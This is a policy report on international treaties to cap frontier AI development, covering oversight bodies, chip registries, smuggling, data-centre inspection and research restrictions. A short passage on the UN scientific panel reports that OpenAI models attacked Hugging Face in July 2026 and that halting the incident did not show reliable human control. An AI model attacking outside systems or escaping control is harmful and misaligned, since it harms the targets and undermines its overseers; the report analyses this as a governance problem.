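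Companies could also capture the body, because most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies it would regulate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Trager and colleagues suggest electing the body's staff for limited terms, with quotas for different regions. Short terms would help prevent any one country from building up a permanent group of loyal officials, but staff who expected to leave soon might be thinking about their next job at an AI company. A ban on moving directly to a regulated company would reduce this risk, though it would make recruitment harder.

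Funding can give governments more leverage over the body. If only the United States and China paid for it, either could cripple it by withholding its share. Contributions from all members would reduce this danger, but only slightly if those two countries still paid most of the budget.

Inspectors need access to secret information, and governments worry about who else will get it. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The reports badly damaged the inspectors' claim to be neutral. Trager and colleagues also cite evidence that some countries used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

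Both MIRI drafts would let inspectors see a developer's data only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. But the two-country version requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments. This stops either government from suspecting that the body is hiding something, but it could also reveal each side's methods to the other's developers. The harm might be modest for new training runs, because the larger runs could use only techniques from an approved list. The book's draft protects secrets better but requires governments to trust the agency's judgement about who is cheating.

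### Appeals

Under both drafts, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but MIRI chose a shorter period because AI changes quickly. If the explanation did not satisfy the complainant, the Executive Council would decide.

In the two-country version, an accused council member would therefore help judge its own case. A smaller country would have no independent court to protect it from a ruling that suited the two powers. The convention at least encourages members to take some disputes to the International Court of Justice.

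Developers also need a way to challenge mistakes. In the book's draft, a training application counts as approved if the agency does not reply or extend its deadline within 30 days. Governments can appeal against excessive delays, but companies can't appeal directly. A small independent tribunal could hear companies' cases, but a pause should probably stay in force until it rules, since a developer could otherwise finish training a dangerous model before the case was decided.

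### What exists in 2026

No international AI body now operating can license a model, inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is the closest to the commission Ho and colleagues described. It has 40 experts from all regions and can assess evidence, but its findings do not bind governments.

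The panel warned in a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026 that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, on 21 September. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's finding that stopping the incident did not show that people could reliably control such systems. The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which would make it a concern for governments jointly as well as for companies. An international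 panel can therefore produce a useful assessment within about two months of an incident, at least when it doesn't need every government to approve the text.

Whether governments will trust the UN's AI panel is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels must be politically relevant enough for governments to use and independent enough for their science to be credible. It warns that institutions that lose this balance lose their authority. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel has already made a political choice by defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He believes this could lead to policies that overlook their responsibility. The omission matters for capability limits because any useful limit has to bind particular developers.

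The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance together with the panel. Governments, companies and other groups held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a place to be heard, but it cannot make binding rules.

National AI safety institutes could use their technical expertise to train an oversight body's first inspectors. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024 to cooperate on testing models. China was not among them. Ansari notes that the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The network has no authority of its own to examine a model.

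In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing AI with developing countries and coordinating national rules and standards. In Ho and colleagues' terms, that would make it part standards body and part Frontier AI Collaborative, not an inspectorate. An organisation based in China could give Beijing more reason to support common standards, but the United States is unlikely to let it inspect American laboratories.

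### How the body would revise a limit

International organisations usually change their rules slowly. Governments began serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention around 1980, and it entered into force in 1997. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for three years, the interval between review conferences in MIRI's drafts, AI could handle tasks 35 to 500 times as complex. A working limit would slow the increase, but three years would still be a long time to wait for an overdue correction.

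Both drafts let the Director-General lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the two-country version, either government could restore the old threshold by refusing to agree.

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable AI systems as methods improve, so a deadlocked council would weaken the limit by default. Negotiators could reverse this default by making an emergency change permanent unless the council voted to cancel it, or by having the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it. But an overcautious rule could then last for years because one government benefited from keeping it.

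### When to lift it

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year. It does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

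Someone would have to decide which scientists count toward the scientific condition and how much agreement satisfies it. The people who understand frontier models best often own shares in the companies that build them, while others have spent years arguing that superintelligence is too dangerous. A body like the UN panel could make the assessment, but governments would have a strong interest in who sat on it.

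Scher and colleagues offer more specific tests for when the limit could end. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, along with a consensus that their methods worked. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. A record of solved problems is easier to check than a consensus, but it can't prove that methods that worked on weaker systems will work on superintelligence. Each added condition also makes it less likely that the limit will ever end.

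Public buy-in is also hard to define. Governments could measure it with opinion polls, referendums or votes in national legislatures, but these might give different answers, and some countries do not let people express their views freely. A majority of the world's population might also approve while most people in some countries objected. MIRI's two-country draft requires no public vote, and members outside the council could only recommend changes.

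A temporary limit could also become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a term of 25 years until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. MIRI's drafts have no end date, and under the two-country version either government could refuse to lift the limit, however strong the evidence of safety. An expiry date would force governments to reconsider, but it would also give developers a date to prepare for, and the limit might lapse during a political quarrel when the danger was greatest.

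A country could leave with 12 months' notice. Under both drafts, it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would make it hard for a country to leave and then race to develop more capable AI, but it would also make leaving a poor option for a country that believed the limit no longer served its purpose.

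## Checking chips and data centres

To check a limit on compute, inspectors have to find out how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing. Each task is more intrusive than the last. A rival government learns little of use from a count of chips, but a full record of what the chips compute would contain a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a military's.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four claims, all of which must be true if a country is complying:

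1. The work that the country declared is the work that actually ran.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres.

A government that wants to cheat only needs to defeat one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so improving the other three does little good. Baker and colleagues identify six layers of checks that could each, in principle, cover all four claims: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start quickly, but the technical ones need much more research before they could stop a determined government.

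### Counting the chips

Factories are the best place to start counting AI chips because there are so few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a frontier AI processor to its memory, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory. A treaty could require manufacturers to give every AI chip a unique number and enter it in a registry that tracks the chip through testing, packaging and installation until it is destroyed. Inspectors could then compare one firm's records with another's. If a packaging plant reported 100,000 finished chips but had received enough memory for 150,000, inspectors would know to ask what happened to the remaining memory.

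Ansari rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. However, someone could copy a printed number, and identifying chips by tiny physical differences between them still needs research.

A registry that began tomorrow would not include the chips already in use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. (The 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite appear to be the same estimate, so they are probably H100-equivalents too. A newer chip can count as more than two.)

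Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Owners*, which relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The dataset covers who owns the chips, but not who uses them or for what.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the dataset links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies and another 1.12 million to China but to no particular company, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. At the speeds assumed earlier, a million H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, more than any of the proposed ceilings allows. That is an extreme upper bound, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

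Records from Taiwan also leave out the chips that China makes itself. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced production lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. A wafer is a disc of silicon that yields many chips. The firm calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be more than enough to make the processors for millions of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. These forecasts cover capacity rather than finished AI chips, which also need advanced memory. Huawei is also building its own factories, so inspectors would need access to several Chinese companies.

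Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret, and that governments could halt production at any known factory that refused inspection.

### Chips that go missing

American export controls provide some evidence of how well chips can be tracked today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). In Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), Huang explains that the chips are hard to follow because Nvidia sells them to computer makers, which combine them with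 other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how much dealers in China's grey market were selling. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent.

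Some of the alleged schemes are very large. Fortune (2026) reports that in March American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. In a smaller case, prosecutors said a fake property company in Florida was a front for sending 400 Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Comparing import records with an on-site count revealed the gap, and a chip registry would let inspectors make that comparison routinely.

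Public records are useful for proving that particular chips moved, but they give little idea of how many moved in total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. Both figures are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate.

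Smuggling might be rarer under a treaty. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so American officials have had to police the trade without the Chinese government's help. A treaty would oblige both governments to stop it. But a government that wanted to cheat could organise the smuggling itself.

Legal exports are easier to follow, because licence applications would give inspectors at least a list of buyers. A US rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

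### Finding where the chips are

A government that joined a treaty would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them to count the chips. The inspectors would leave security cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen between visits. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready, and reports that Wasil and colleagues found in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) that it needs some more research but no breakthrough. Baker and colleagues would borrow another practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

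Inspectors have to know about a site before they can visit it, and satellites can help to find one because chips produce a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the site could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and that such equipment looks out of place at a site that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

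A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw loads like that. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably too low. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, while they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

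Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings, especially as it becomes easier to train a model across many small sites. Chips could eventually report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies timed by several servers could narrow down the area.

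Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and rates the software version as near-term. The method depends on the key inside each chip staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so inspectors would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

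### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Inspectors could read these logs today, but they need independent ways to check them because the logs come from the organisation under inspection.

#### Power and current sensors

Training and inference use a chip differently, and the differences show up in the electric current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, inference and idling, so that anything unfamiliar would trigger it. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes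 of training mixed with ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The result is promising, but inspectors cannot yet rely on it. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an opponent who adapted to the detector. A faulty recording of the permitted work can also stop the detector from working without any warning. Kimpson cites two earlier kinds of detector that learned from examples of training and reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but one caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in an unfamiliar way.

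False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with the same error rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

Power measurements can also support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate the total work the chips did, subtract the work the operator has proved legitimate, and check that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run.

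#### Network taps

Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could learn a lot by monitoring the connections between them. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every connection would require redesigning some of the hardware around the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside link only fast enough for text. The group could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This limit will become less useful as developers learn to train models with less communication.

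*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. Harack and colleagues had proposed a similar "digital perimeter" in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues' device would compute hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints, of all the data going in or out. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the data matched the hashes and whether the work was allowed. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

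The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out or laying another cable. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

#### Re-running part of the work

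In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run without repeating all of it. As Ansari describes it, chips would periodically save the model's weights, and a server the inspectors trust would store a hash of each copy. Inspectors would later choose some chips to examine and obtain the records for that part of the run. They could confirm that the saved weights matched the hashes, then repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy to see whether it led to the next. The developer would struggle to falsify the records later because the inspectors would already have the hashes.

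A match is good evidence that the declared training took place, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests. Because a match doesn't show whether the developer also ran undeclared training, the method needs to be used alongside compute accounting. The method also needs a computing facility that both sides trust, and Ansari classes it as requiring research and development.

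#### Chips that keep their own records

The most direct approach is to build chips that count their own operations and sign the total with a secret key. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in early 2027, they would be ready for a treaty between mid-2032 and early 2035.

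The H100 supports confidential computing, which shields a program and its data even from the machine's owner. This could let a developer prove which program had run without revealing the model. But Ansari reports that the current version does not work across multiple chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips could stop an owner from falsifying the record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

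Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. A government laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. The greater danger is a hidden weakness added to every chip during design or manufacture. American inspectors would worry about this with Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors with Nvidia's.

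A separate guard processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, would avoid some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari reports that the designers themselves expect high physical security to take several years. More ambitious designs would block a large training run until several governments had approved it electronically. Ansari calls that idea speculative, since nobody has built a prototype. Importing countries may also object to any chip that foreign governments can switch off.

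The readiness ratings in this table mostly follow Ansari's.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory records and a registry | How many chips exist and who should have them | Older chips and unmonitored factories | Production and sales figures | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | That declared chips are in place | Undeclared sites | Layout and equipment | Works today |
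| Satellite images and power records | Where large sites are | Small or concealed sites | Locations and size | Works today for large sites |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that are off or have stolen keys | Approximate location | Near-term |
| Operators' logs | What the operator claims to have run | False or missing entries | Customers and their usage | Works today |
| Power and current sensors | Whether activity looks like permitted work | Some disguised work | Patterns of activity | Rough versions work today; reliable ones need development |
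| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Results that leave by another route | All traffic, unless inspectors see only hashes | Needs development |
| Partial re-running | That declared training took place | Undeclared training | Weights, data and code | Needs development |
| On-chip metering and secure hardware | How much a chip did, and which programs it ran | Older or compromised chips | Detailed records of use | Needs development |
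| Chips that require several governments' approval | That nobody started an unapproved run on them | Chips without the feature | Plans for training runs | Speculative |

### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state has a million H100s but declares only 990,000. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, the other 10,000 could do this much work in six months:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

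That is 63 times MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But it is about 6 per cent of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training, and the hidden chips would take almost eight years to reach that limit. Inspectors therefore have to find much smaller stocks of chips to enforce a strict ceiling than a loose one.

Whether a registry would reveal hidden chips depends on where they came from. If the state bought them openly from monitored factories, their serial numbers would be on its list and it would have to say where each chip was. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. The state might say that a missing chip had broken, so the registry would also need proof of destruction. If smugglers had brought the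 chips in after the registry began, the shortfall would show up in the country that lost them.

Chips that arrived before the treaty or came from an unmonitored factory would not be on any list, so no sample would include them. Public estimates are far too rough to reveal a hidden stock of about 10,000 chips. The range of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips spans 1.3 million chips, 130 times that number.

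If the state put all 10,000 chips in one building, the site would be about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site ten times larger could escape detection if its owner concealed it, though that would be difficult. If the state divided the chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings, satellite images would probably be little help.

The network taps, current sensors and re-running would not reveal the hidden chips, however well they worked, because inspectors would be using them only on the other 990,000. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

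Intelligence agencies and insiders might do better, since a secret project still needs builders, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues point out that elaborate concealment can make a leak more likely. A state that built its data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there might talk.

The state could also keep all million chips in declared data centres and hide only what 10,000 of them were doing. Sensors and taps would then be useful, but they would have to be very accurate, because an error of 1 per cent in accounting for the chips' work could hide the entire secret project.

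Several weak methods can add up to a good chance of detection. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the project within six months, and failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a competent government would plan against all three methods at once. Discovery after six months might also be too late, because the hidden chips could have finished their training run by then.

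If inspectors track all new chips, a hidden stock of chips cannot grow, and it will gradually shrink as chips fail. Over time, however, better algorithms will let the remaining chips do more.

### Reassuring a rival without giving away secrets

The simplest way to make checking more reliable is to give inspectors more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would already make a secret training run extremely difficult. Inspectors would work alongside a company's staff, question them, and examine its equipment and digital records. Scher and Thiergart also write that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. That may be right, but governments might refuse to grant that access.

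Baker and colleagues cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who have studied why arms control is so rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to tell whether a state is complying, but that what they see may also help its rival gain a military advantage. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two states will not agree, even if both want to limit their weapons.

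Inspections can expose secrets, and in some ways this risk is greater with AI. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who copies a model's weights leaves with a copy of the thing being inspected. Even a few notes about a training method could help a competitor. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work, and a list of their locations could help an enemy choose targets.

Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider records of what chips do much more sensitive than records of who owns them. A government might ask to exempt its military data centres from those records, but in the example above, exempting 1 per cent of the chips would allow the same run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

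Privacy-preserving checks are meant to let inspectors learn whether a state is complying without learning much else. Baker and colleagues describe a secure facility that both sides would control. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the surrounding room and everything that left it, so it could be sure its data stayed inside. Models, data and code would go in, and only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would come out.

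Cankaya and colleagues' network device divides control in a similar way. A splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that they were getting only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. For simpler sensors, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one published design and take apart a random sample to look for hidden spying equipment.

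Some of this has already been tried. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, on a pilot that used confidential computing for safety tests. However, checking a cooperative company is much easier than checking a rival government, which might be able to defeat the hardware's security.

Even good privacy technology involves a compromise between privacy and verification. The side being inspected will want to examine a test beforehand to make sure it doesn't extract secrets, but the more it knows about the test, the more easily it can cheat. A pass-or-fail result also gives inspectors little to go on when something looks suspicious, so they may then need to see the underlying data. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally conflict.

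Governments that wanted a treaty soon would therefore have to accept inspectors in their data centres and the loss of some secrets. They could reduce the intrusion by waiting for better technology, but inspectors may later have to find every chip sold before a registry exists.

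## Restricting and monitoring research

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better algorithms and training data would let AI keep improving even under a strict compute cap. MIRI's draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

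### Why a compute cap does little to slow research

A compute cap would slow research by itself if new ideas took a lot of compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, used the original papers to estimate the compute behind 36 innovations that went into the main training runs of two families of open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A cap on total operations of about 10²¹ FLOP, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. Eight H100s can do that much work in under four days. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a single H100 could now repeat them in a little over a day.

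These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run. A researcher with eight chips might therefore be unable to tell that an idea was good. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that if the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. A strict cap might then slow research noticeably. But researchers short of compute would learn to use it more efficiently, and Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

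Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than today's machine learning might need far less compute. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Governments that relied on compute limits would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. On this view, restricting a small amount of research now would avoid that much greater intrusion.

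### Drawing the line

The two-country draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
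- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division within the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban is broad so that a company could not escape the rules by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

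The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. It restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would make them even slightly more capable or efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The narrower wording would disrupt less work, but officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically".

Both drafts restrict research into training models with half the usual compute. A 5 per cent saving is harder to classify because it is not dramatic, but fourteen such savings together would more than halve the compute needed. Other improvements shorten training without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, a technique from 2022, does this by making better use of the chip, and it gives the same results as the method it replaced. It does not weaken a cap on total FLOP, but it would let a hidden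 cluster finish training sooner. The book's draft clearly covers FlashAttention, while the two-country draft might not.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is an even harder case. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. Later that year, a Stanford-led group used tests based on this behaviour to design a new kind of model that could generate text faster than a Transformer. The original finding helped people understand AI systems, which a pause is supposed to give them time to do, but it also helped others improve those systems.

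The two-country draft judges research by its effect, so an interpretability finding that improves efficiency would not be exempt because of the researcher's good intentions. The book's draft invites governments to fund interpretability while restricting any resulting gain in efficiency. Both drafts would have each government set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. An interpretability researcher could use it to report the improvement, continue the work under monitoring, and publish the rest. This will not always work, because a clear explanation of how a model does something may be enough for a competent engineer to build a better one.

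A method for training a model across scattered sites is the easiest of these cases to classify, because both drafts name it. It would be restricted even if it made no model more capable, since it would let developers avoid the large data centres that inspectors can find. It also has harmless uses, such as letting several hospitals train a shared model without sending one another patients' records, though the same software might later work for a much larger model. Regulators could license the hospitals' project and restrict work on scaling the method up, but they could not undo what Google DeepMind and others have already published.

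### Deciding who is covered

Far more people know something about AI than could advance it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, the main chip companies employ around a million people, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. In 2025, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

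Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter in total. Governments could plausibly track that many, but the list would miss newcomers, and people who were never on it might develop a different approach to AI. The two-country draft provides for monitoring where former AI researchers work and would let American and Chinese officials interview them, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. The book's draft also provides for monitoring their whereabouts.

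Most researchers would probably stop if the work became illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Governments could also offer researchers other jobs. In 1994, the United States, Russia and others set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers would cost more to employ, but there are not very many of them.

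### Watching for forbidden research

Scher, lead author of the two-country draft, examines 28 ways to enforce such rules against three kinds of violator: governments with secret projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting on their own. Scher sorts the methods by target and ranks them informally within each group.

| Target | Number of methods | Highest-ranked method | Main gap |
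|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Small, loyal teams |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Work done on other computers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Whatever has already spread |

#### Secret projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding a secret project. Both drafts would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, cancel any contract that forbade whistleblowers to speak, and treat retaliation as a treaty violation. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that a government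 might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it.

Interviews could also begin quickly, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. International search warrants might turn up notes and records of experiments, because researchers find it hard to work without writing things down. Police could run sting operations, posing as a secret project that was hiring or as someone looking for chips to rent. Scher also includes lie detectors, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result could at most be a reason to investigate further.

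#### Declared companies and chips

Companies with the skills to do forbidden research would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. To protect a company's other secrets, an AI system could read its code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also station auditors inside the company, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden work. This would do little to stop a company determined to cheat, but it would make the signers personally responsible for lying.

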